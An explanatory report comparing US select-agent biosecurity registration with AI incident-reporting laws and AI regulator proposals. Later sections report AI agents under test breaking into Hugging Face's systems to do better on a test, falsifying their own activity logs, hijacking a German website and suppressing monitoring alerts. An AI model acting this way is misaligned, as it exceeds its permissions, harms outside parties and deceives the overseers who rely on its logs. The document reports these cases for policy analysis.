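In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. That October, the Patriot Act barred certain people, such as those with serious criminal convictions, from possessing listed agents. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002 closed the gap in the 1996 law by making everyone who possessed a listed agent register. The new rules took effect on 7 February 2003.

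### How the programme works

The CDC and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) jointly run the registry as the Federal Select Agent Program. An organisation that wants to hold a listed agent submits a form naming the agents, the rooms, the people who will have access and the work they will do. The FBI checks each person's records, and inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate. Certificates and personal clearances usually last three years. Laboratories update their entries in a shared online database and need permission for each transfer of an agent.

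The programme's annual report gives these figures for 2024:

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered organisations at year end | 230 |
| Of which hold the most dangerous agents ("Tier 1") | 119 |
| People cleared for access at year end | 8,902 |
| People refused clearance | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |
| Reports of theft | 0 |
| Reports of loss | 9 |
| Reports of release | 273 |
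| Reports of an agent found in a sample | 1,484 |

The last four rows are event reports, which laboratories must send in addition to registering. A "release" includes any spill, needle prick or animal bite that might have exposed a worker. None of the 273 releases made anybody ill. Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of them. Typically, a hospital or testing laboratory handles a patient's sample on an open bench and finds out later what was in it. It must then tell the programme and either register, pass the sample to a registered laboratory or destroy it. Of the 945 people who needed medical checks or treatment after a release, 876 worked at unregistered laboratories, so much of the programme's information about accidents comes from laboratories that are not registered with it.

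Most of the losses were also less serious than they sound. The laboratory found the missing material in one case, and the other eight were record-keeping errors, such as a scientist using up a vial without recording it.

The US health and agriculture departments (HHS and USDA) counted 83 thefts, losses and releases between February 2003 and the end of 2006, about 21 a year, in an early report to Congress. The 2024 total was 282. Laboratories have probably become better at reporting, since a thirteenfold rise in accidents would be hard to reconcile with the lack of illness.

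Event reports depend on the holder's honesty. In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University was infected with a listed agent in the laboratory, and the university did not tell the CDC until April 2007, after an outside campaigner had demanded its records. The CDC suspended the university's work with listed agents, and the university later paid a $1 million penalty.

### Four tests of the registry

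| Episode | Who found the problem | How long it took | What the registry showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Doctors treating victims | Almost seven years to name a culprit | No full list of holders existed |
| Smallpox vials, 2014 | A government scientist clearing a storeroom | About 60 years | Nothing |
| Live anthrax shipments, 2015 | A private laboratory that received a sample | More than ten years | The sender, but not the recipients |
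| Reedley laboratory, 2022 | A city building-code officer | Unknown | Nothing |

Scientists identified the strain in the 2001 anthrax letters within weeks, but the FBI could not look up which laboratories had it. That November, FBI officials told senators that they did not know how many American laboratories handled anthrax. Investigators had to compile the list themselves and demand samples from each one, and they eventually collected more than 1,000 samples from about 20 laboratories.

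Genetic tests on those samples pointed to one flask at the army's research institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher who kept the flask, killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. The Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone, while his lawyer maintained that he was innocent. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it.

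A registry would probably have saved the investigators some weeks or months at the start. Most of the delay came later, because scientists had to invent the genetic tests. The registry would also have needed to record strains, as today's database does, because many more laboratories had anthrax than had this particular strain.

If the Justice Department was right that Ivins carried out the attack, a registry would have done little to prevent it. He worked openly with anthrax at a famous government laboratory that any registry would have included. The department also alleged that in 2002 he gave investigators a misleading sample from his flask. Since 2012, laboratories with Tier 1 agents have had to assess whether staff are suitable for the work, which addresses this kind of danger better than a registry does.

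After smallpox was eradicated, countries agreed to keep the virus in only two places, one in the United States and one in Russia. On 1 July 2014, an FDA scientist clearing a cold-storage room before an office move found 327 old vials on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus in Maryland. Six contained smallpox virus, apparently from the 1950s, and the virus in two of them was still alive.

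A government laboratory had unknowingly broken the rules for all eleven years that registration had been required. The FDA had taken over the laboratory from the NIH in 1972, and whoever put the vials there had left long ago. An inspector could not have found them by checking registered freezers against the registry, because the storeroom was not registered, and would have had to search every freezer. The NIH later searched its campus and found small amounts of several other listed agents outside registered rooms.

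The system worked much better once someone had opened the box. The scientist's colleagues reported the find to the programme, and within a week the vials were in the CDC's high-security laboratory in Atlanta. Everybody knew whom to call, and nobody disputed that the government could take them.

Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, killed anthrax spores and sent them to other laboratories, which used them to test detection equipment. On 22 May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland told the CDC that spores had grown from a sample that was supposed to be dead. Dugway's method didn't always kill every spore, and its checks had missed the survivors for more than a decade. The Pentagon first said live samples had gone to laboratories in nine states. Over the following months the known total rose to nearly 200 laboratories, including some abroad. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, though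 some workers took antibiotics as a precaution.

Dugway had registered, and the information it had registered was correct. But the registry relied on holders to identify their materials correctly, and Dugway wrongly believed the anthrax it shipped was dead. The rules did not cover dead anthrax, so recipients needed neither a registration nor permission for the transfer. Officials traced the samples through the army's own shipping records.

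USA Today reported that regulators had already faulted Dugway for a similar failure in 2007. In 2016 the GAO found 21 incidents since 2003 in which laboratories had failed to kill an agent completely. The programme had initially identified only ten, partly because its reporting form had no field for that kind of accident. As with Form PF's combined figure for bonds and futures, regulators received the information in a form that hid the pattern. In 2017 the programme began requiring laboratories to show that their methods of killing listed agents worked.

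In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a building-code officer in Reedley, California, saw a garden hose sticking out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found laboratory equipment, about 1,000 mice and freezers holding thousands of vials. Jia Bei Zhu, a Chinese citizen wanted in Canada, ran the site under a false name. The fullest account is *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, by the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party.

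Harper referred the case to the county and to the FBI. The FBI closed its inquiry about two months later because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction there. Local officials say that the CDC would not help and sometimes hung up on them. The CDC sent a team on 2 May 2023, five months after the discovery, and only after the local congressman had intervened. The team read the labels and listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including HIV and tuberculosis. It tested nothing, although many vials were unlabelled or labelled in code and the city offered to pay for testing. It still reported no evidence of select agents.

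In July, workers emptying the building reported a freezer labelled "Ebola", which is a listed agent. A local official emailed the CDC that afternoon. The CDC replied the next morning, but a court-ordered clean-up had already destroyed the contents, so nobody can now establish what they were. There is no photograph of the label. The committee called the CDC's refusal to test "baffling", while the CDC told Newsweek that it "strongly disputes" the criticism.

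If the labels were right, Zhu did not have to register, because the programme covers only laboratories that hold listed agents. There is no federal list of other laboratories. The Reedley laboratory escaped reporting because of what it apparently held, whereas Archegos had escaped it because of the kind of company it was. If the labels were wrong, the law required Zhu to register, but a fugitive using a false name was unlikely to do so.

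The committee found that American laboratories had supplied many of the vials. It suggested treating dangerous germs more like the cold medicine used to make methamphetamine, which buyers can get only by showing identification. That seems more promising than a wider registry, because the duty would fall on established suppliers with a reputation to lose. Regulators could similarly have found Archegos through its banks.

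Zhu's case also shows how little officials may do with a lead. On 31 January 2026 investigators searched a house Zhu owned in Las Vegas, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security. Lawfare reports that several visitors to the house had become "deathly ill", while ABC News' *1,000 samples sent for testing after possible biological lab found* (2026) traces the case to another code-violation call. In either account, neither the registry nor the Reedley investigation led officials to the house, although Reedley's city manager, Nicole Zieba, said in ABC30's *Illegal Reedley biolab connected to lab found at Las Vegas home* that in 2023 "we knew there were ties to Las Vegas". Zhu's lawyer said he believed his client had nothing to do with the Las Vegas site.

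This time the FBI sent more than 1,000 samples for testing. But improper storage had degraded many of them so badly that the FBI could not say for certain which agents had been there. KTNV's *Inside the Las Vegas biolab* reports that the tests found influenza samples and components of medical tests and vaccines.

In May 2026 a jury convicted Zhu of conspiracy, selling more than a million false Covid-19 tests and lying to the FDA. None of the charges concerned the vials, Zieba notes in ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026). The court postponed the sentencing to 26 October and then put it off again, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026).

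### Do the rules deter useful research?

Many scientists have argued since 2002 that the rules drive people away from work that protects the public, such as developing vaccines. A laboratory has to pay for security, have its staff cleared, wait for permission to share samples and risk penalties over paperwork. Some laboratories destroyed old collections rather than register them.

The case of Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, worried scientists most. In January 2003 he reported 30 vials of plague bacteria missing, and dozens of FBI agents came to investigate. He then said he had probably destroyed the vials by accident. A jury acquitted him of lying about them but convicted him on 47 other counts, mostly about his research contracts, and he went to prison. A scientist who followed the case might well hesitate to report a loss.

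The best evidence on how the rules affected the amount of research is mixed. Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2010) examined publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the 2002 act. The number of papers, the number of scientists writing them and collaboration between institutions all grew, so the rules do not seem to have emptied the field. But turnover among the scientists rose, and each million dollars of federal money produced between a fifth and a half as many papers as before. Some of that fall is probably due to the surge in funding after 2001, much of which must have gone on buildings and on projects that would take years to publish. The rules probably account for some of it too.

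The programme's own figures do not settle the question either. The number of registered organisations has mostly fallen since 2015, and 105 withdrew over ten years. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, but an organisation that had lost patience with the programme would say the same. Registration can be slow, as one of the seven applications approved in 2024 dated from 2019.

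The strongest complaint is about counting vials. Bacteria and viruses multiply, so a thief can take a trace from a vial, grow more and leave the count unchanged. A National Research Council committee concluded in 2009 that counting vials of such agents gave a false sense of security, and that controlling who could reach them was better. In 2017 laboratories and experts were still telling the GAO that checking inventories left inspectors less time for safety. The nine losses of 2024, nearly all record-keeping errors, fit that complaint. Counting makes more sense for poisons, which don't reproduce.

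*American scientists see prosecutions as part of federal campaign against them* (Spokesman-Review, 2026) describes a newer worry for scientists, a rise in arrests and public condemnation of federal virologists during one of the worst Ebola epidemics on record. These cases are little evidence about registration itself, but people choosing a career may not separate the two.

### Reviews and changes up to 2026

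The government has tried several times to concentrate the rules on the most dangerous agents. President Obama's Executive Order 13546 (2010), reprinted by CustomsMobile, called for security of these agents "appropriate to their risk" and for less harm to legitimate work. It led to the Tier 1 category and a shorter list. After the accidents of 2014 and 2015, the White House commissioned two sets of recommendations, and the CDC reviewed its own part of the programme. The first public annual report came out in June 2016, according to CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*.

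In 2017 the GAO raised the more basic problem that the health and agriculture departments own some of the laboratories their officials inspect. It recommended that the programme assess the risks this poses to its independence. The concern is plausible, since the smallpox vials were in a health department building.

The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024) revised the USDA's part of the list, and the health department revised its own, both effective 16 January 2025. The agencies removed three species of *Brucella*, the bacteria that laboratories most often registered with the CDC. Those three species accounted for 240 of the 1,484 reports of agents found in samples in 2024, so later totals will fall for reasons unrelated to safety.

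In a January 2024 notice in the Federal Register (2024), the agencies also proposed requiring reports when someone discovers a listed agent. An explicit reporting duty would suit cases like the smallpox vials, but it would still depend on someone finding the material by chance.

President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 addresses part of the gap that Reedley exposed. It told the White House science office to develop a strategy for tracking dangerous biological research done without federal money, and to propose legislation where the government lacks the power to track it. Until then, federal policy on risky experiments had mostly applied to federally funded scientists. But the order is about research that could make germs more dangerous, and most of what the CDC listed at Reedley was ordinary disease samples in bad freezers.

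A lapse in government funding also limited the programme's work for 43 days in late 2025. The programme had delivered every inspection report on schedule in the previous three years, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. In 2025 it delivered 88 percent of its 164 reports on time, and the lapse accounted for 19 of the 20 late ones.

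## What AI reporting rules collect, set beside the older regimes

Every American laboratory that holds anthrax has to register it with the federal government, but AI developers have no comparable federal duty. The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law as of September 2026, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, so the American reporting duties come from state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The European Union has its own law. All four laws target the few companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models, such as OpenAI.

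### California's incident reports

The California Legislature acted first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 calculations (a hundred trillion trillion). Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as large and have extra duties.

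A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The law lists four kinds of incident:

1. Somebody gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves), and death or injury results.
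2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve an AI model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

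The first three kinds of incident count only once somebody has suffered harm. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill, late amendments limited certain kinds of incident to those that cause harm. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The report can be very short. It gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The Office of Emergency Services must review it and may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The law does not let the office order a company to do anything. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report. Smaller frontier developers must report too, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

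Officials can also learn of a danger from a company's staff. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees who warn the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can speak up before anyone is hurt, so whistleblowing could partly make up for the narrow definition of an incident. But the protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* objects that this leaves out thousands of junior and mid-level staff, as well as freelancers and outside partners. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report that a company has broken SB 53, but it is less help to an engineer who sees a danger that breaks no rule.

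### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The last three kinds of incident it covers are worded almost exactly as in California, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and large developers must register with that office. The office can write rules, so it could ask for fuller reports without a new law.

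Illinois enacted its law, SB 315, in July 2026. From January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. The 72 hours start when a company has enough facts to reasonably believe that the incident happened, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). This makes it harder for a company to delay a report by investigating for months.

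From January 2028 large developers in Illinois must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the act. Neither California nor New York requires this. Skadden writes that the developer must send the audit report to officials within 30 days, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that officials receive it on request. If officials must request the report, those who don't suspect a problem may never see it.

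Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national standard, since developers sell the same models everywhere. A developer could still have to report the same serious incident separately to three states. All three laws let regulators accept an equivalent federal rule instead, so the duplication would end if Congress or a federal agency wrote one and the states accepted it.

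The EU's AI Act applies its reporting duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a broader term there than in finance, meaning a danger of large-scale harm to public health, safety, basic rights or society. The act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold.

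Developers of these models must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and several other leading developers have signed, sets firmer deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

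### The AI rules beside the older regimes

| Regime | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Secret? | What officials may then do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, incidents | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services | Yes, with yearly public totals | Review and pass on; attorney general can seek penalties |
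| California SB 53, internal use | Large frontier developers | Calendar | Every three months, or another schedule the company sets | Office of Emergency Services | Yes | No specific power |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes | Write rules; seek penalties |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency agency and attorney general | Yes, with yearly public totals | Review; seek penalties |
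| Illinois SB 315 audits, from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Calendar | Yearly | The same two, and the public in summary | Partly | Seek penalties |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | Yes | Demand documents, test the model, restrict or recall it, fine the company |
| Form PF | Advisers to private funds | Calendar | 60 days after the quarter for large hedge fund advisers | SEC, CFTC and stability council | Yes, with public totals | Study risks; examine the adviser |
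| Form PF 72-hour report | Large hedge fund advisers | Extraordinary loss or similar shock | 72 hours | SEC | Yes | Contact or examine the adviser |
| Drug adverse-event reports | Drug makers | Serious, unexpected harm | 15 days | FDA | Mostly public, without patients' names | Change the label, restrict or stop sales |
| Select-agent registration | Holders of listed germs and toxins | Possession; theft, loss or release | Before possession; at once after an accident | CDC or USDA | Yes, with yearly public totals | Inspect; refuse or cancel registration |

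The AI deadlines are as short as those in the older regimes. New York and Illinois set the same 72-hour deadline as the SEC, and California set the same 15-day deadline as the FDA.

The state AI laws have much narrower triggers than the biosecurity rules, under which laboratories must report releases of listed germs even when nobody falls ill. If only illnesses had counted, the total for 2024 would have been zero instead of 273, and officials would have learned nothing about how often containment fails.

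California's office also has much less power than the FDA or the CDC. SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the reports. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for future policy. Reports that arrive late or lead to no immediate action can still serve that purpose, as Form PF's did. But the legislature's own findings state that prompt reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively", which is a promise of earlier action. The Carnegie report also says California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

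Nobody has yet published a count of the incident reports received. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymised totals on 1 January 2027. California's tracking page for that report, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists none as filed. The attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is due the same day as the totals.

The first total could be very low. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said in August 2026 that no frontier company had met the thresholds for a report when the law passed, and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has questioned compliance with another part of the law, alleging that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had promised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated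 California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). A total of zero could therefore mean that nothing serious had happened, that the definition was too narrow, or that companies had not reported.

### What no AI rule collects regularly

AI regulators receive almost no periodic reports of the kind that financial regulators can use to watch a risk grow.

One gap is computing use, which is a rough guide to how large a model a company is training and how many copies it is running. The state laws use computing only to decide who is covered and don't make companies report it. The EU learns when a model crosses its threshold and can request the training figure, but it doesn't collect regular updates. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first attempt at periodic reporting. Under it, the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on large training runs and computing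 clusters, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

Internal use is a partial exception. Every three months, or on another "reasonable" schedule they choose, large developers must send California a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. The law doesn't specify what the summary must contain, so a company could comply without stating how many AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) it runs, which systems they can reach, or how often its staff have had to stop one. A fund adviser would tell officials very little if it could decide when to file Form PF and summarise its own view of its risks instead of reporting its positions.

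No AI law requires a record of which firms depend on which model. Suppose two hospital chains, three payment companies and an airline all run agents built on the same model. A fault in it could disrupt all six at once, much as the invented borrower Northgate could hurt three banks, but no official would have a list of all six. The closest thing is an EU financial rule, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which makes banks and insurers keep a register of their technology suppliers, including any that sell them AI. It does not cover hospitals or airlines.

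### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to do better on the test. The episode is the best available check on how the American rules work, because it involved a large developer, a model acting without permission and a victim outside OpenAI.

The public learned of it from OpenAI, which announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). More detail came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them access only to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and investigation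 had worked. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that it remains an open question what the company knew and when.

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson later said that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

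That reading is easy to defend for the first three kinds of incident, since nobody is known to have died or been injured and no one has suggested damage near $1 billion. It is harder to defend for the fourth. Mission Local reports that the agents falsified parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer to defeat its monitoring. They did so during a test of hacking skill, which was presumably not designed to find out whether they would deceive OpenAI. To count as the fourth kind, the incident must also have shown a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The law lets the company make that judgement first, and a company has an obvious reason to say no.

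New York's law would probably not have helped even if it had been in force, because its shorter deadline would not apply to an incident outside the definition. The EU's code comes closer, since it allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a covered model. But the reports are confidential, and the Commission could not fine anyone until twelve days after OpenAI's announcement.

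Even under a broader California law, officials might not have learned of this break-in any sooner. If OpenAI discovered it on 13 July, the last day the outside investigators could study, a 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen on 28 July, a week after the public announcement. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 16 July, five days before the announcement.

A broader definition would have been more useful for an earlier incident. According to Mission Local, Reuters tied OpenAI in September to a May case in which agents had hijacked a German website. If SB 53 had covered unauthorised access without injury, and if OpenAI knew about the case at the time, the state would have received a report by mid-June, before the period that METR and Redwood studied. Someone at the emergency office would still have had to recognise that one hijacked website mattered. The office could not have ordered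 OpenAI to stop its tests, but it could have alerted the attorney general or federal agencies. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar cases only after OpenAI's announcement, and SB 53 didn't cover those either.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener was running for Congress when he made the claim, but it is plausible because he had accepted narrower reporting rules to get SB 53 passed.

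The break-in quickly changed OpenAI's position on SB 53. The company had lobbied against the law a year earlier, but on 21 August it asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, during training and testing. One expert suggested that costly new duties could also hold back OpenAI's smaller competitors. Monitoring would help companies notice such incidents, but officials would learn of them only if the state also changed what companies have to report.

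In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Members of Congress asked OpenAI for records and got little. Attorney General Rob Bonta had more success because he could legally demand documents. He opened an investigation after the attack and had subpoenaed OpenAI by the end of September (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026).

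On 16 November, almost four months after the announcement, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The suit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its practices are a "public nuisance", an old legal category for conduct that endangers the community. It asks a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

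Much of the state's public case rests on OpenAI's own disclosures. Bonta cited the company's October report that agents inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding a month later that more capable models are harder to supervise. He also argued that the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company has not been open about them.

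## Arguments for and against using these regimes as models for AI

Academics, think tanks and AI executives have proposed ways for officials to learn about dangerous AI systems without waiting for companies to disclose them. Most of these proposals borrow from finance, medicine or aviation, but they usually focus more on how the older regimes are supposed to work than on how those regimes performed in a crisis.

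### What the proposals borrow

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists in detail what developers could report. Information about how a company builds and uses its models, such as the data and computing behind planned training runs, would go only to the government. Test results, evidence of dangerous abilities and records of incidents would also go to outside experts, and to any other developer that shared its own. The incidents would include near misses, in which nobody was hurt. Laboratories report such accidents to the select-agent programme, but California's AI law mostly does not cover them.

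Kolt and colleagues hope that safety will become an "inherent and uncontroversial" part of AI development, as in mature industries such as health care and finance. Finance is a doubtful example, because fund managers and the agencies still argue about which questions belong on Form PF fifteen years after the SEC adopted it. Credit Suisse also lowered the margin it required from Archegos after hearing that a rival required less.

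*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, Carnegie Endowment) proposes that reporting rules cover any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research, for example $1 billion a year. Existing laws mostly use the number of calculations that went into training a model, which already misses some capable systems. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, but its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 calculations. Such models also do better when they get more computing time to work on a question, which a count of training calculations leaves out. The count is also hard to define, because it could include or exclude training runs that failed and restarted.

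Companies above the spending threshold would regularly disclose any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies they had found in their AI systems, and would report big decisions between those disclosures. Form PF also combines periodic and event reports.

Ball and Ramakrishnan note that American law has regulated companies for centuries, "often with considerable success", citing finance and insurance. The financial cases are more mixed. Archegos did not have to file Form PF because the law exempted its type of company. A spending test would avoid that mistake because it would apply regardless of legal form. But Silicon Valley Bank failed even though two supervisors had strong powers over the whole company.

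Others want officials to supervise AI companies continuously, as they do the largest banks. Peter Wills made this case in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Supervisors could demand any document, question staff and delay or reverse a model's release. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest American banking groups, and similar staffing would be affordable for AI because there are few leading companies. Supporters add that a company can learn to satisfy a fixed form while ignoring its purpose, but that this is harder when an official can ask anything. They accept that supervisors may come to share the outlook of the company they watch, so they propose rotating staff and making officials wait before taking jobs in the industry.

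Supervision gets information to officials faster than reporting forms do. However, the New York Fed had staff inside Lehman for six months and watched it fail stress tests, and Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed. An agency supervising AI would need a reason to expect its own staff to act on what they found.

Tim O'Reilly and Ilan Strauss, who lead the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, take accounting as their model. They want common standards for the measurements that companies already use to run their AI systems. Hedge fund managers similarly asked for Form PF to be limited to data they already keep. Using existing measurements would save companies from having to create new ones, but a company mostly measures what matters to itself. A hedge fund, for example, tracks its own losses but has little reason to track how many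 other funds would have to sell at the same time.

In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) searched all federal agencies for useful case studies. They scored each agency on how much restrictive language its rules contain, how many of its staff have doctorates, how heavily it fines large companies, and how often its rules mention risk assessment and uncertainty. The Environmental Protection Agency came first and the Federal Reserve second.

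The study rightly warns against treating a high score as an endorsement, since none of its five measures shows whether an agency acted in time. The Federal Reserve and the CFTC both scored near the top, yet the Federal Reserve supervised SVB and the CFTC saw nothing alarming in LTCM's filing. The FDA ranked below both, although it acts on most of the signals it investigates. It was in the lowest percentile for uncertainty, which the study measured by counting terms in regulations.

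### A self-regulator on FINRA's model

The proposal that got the most attention in 2026 came from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* suggested a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. AI companies would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts. Leading developers would let the body test their models for up to 30 days before release to check for dangerous skills in hacking and biology and for signs of deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved reliable, developers could release a model in the United States only if it passed. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

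*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea and that OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful". Bloomberg reported within days that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. The administration then drafted an executive order to create such a body, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

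Others want the government itself in charge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. It also reports that the White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

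Two other plans adapt the FINRA model. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) develops a proposal that Thomas first made on Lawfare in April, before Hassabis made his. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, would split the job among several bodies.

| Proposal | Who would run the tests | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Nobody at first; later the body, if a model failed |
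| Amodei | A federal agency | The agency, from the first day |
| Thomas | A self-regulator that all leading developers must join | The self-regulator and its federal supervisor |
| Cato Institute | Several private bodies, each tied to an existing agency | A federal agency, or a private body subject to prompt federal review |
| Bills in Congress | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The government |

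Critics say FINRA has had the information and power to act against brokerages but has used that power too little. Kahn reports that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting used public records of complaints and disciplinary cases to count at least 13 that deserved the label. The firm advises lawyers in securities cases, so it may be inclined to find fault. But a former FINRA enforcement chief has also said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

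The Cato Institute raises a legal problem. Courts let private bodies help regulate an industry only if public officials keep the final say. A federal appeals court has concluded that FINRA probably can't use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC reviews the case. It might therefore be unlawful to let an AI self-regulator block a release overnight, and waiting for a federal review might take too long. Congress could ease this problem by setting short deadlines for the review, as the institute suggests.

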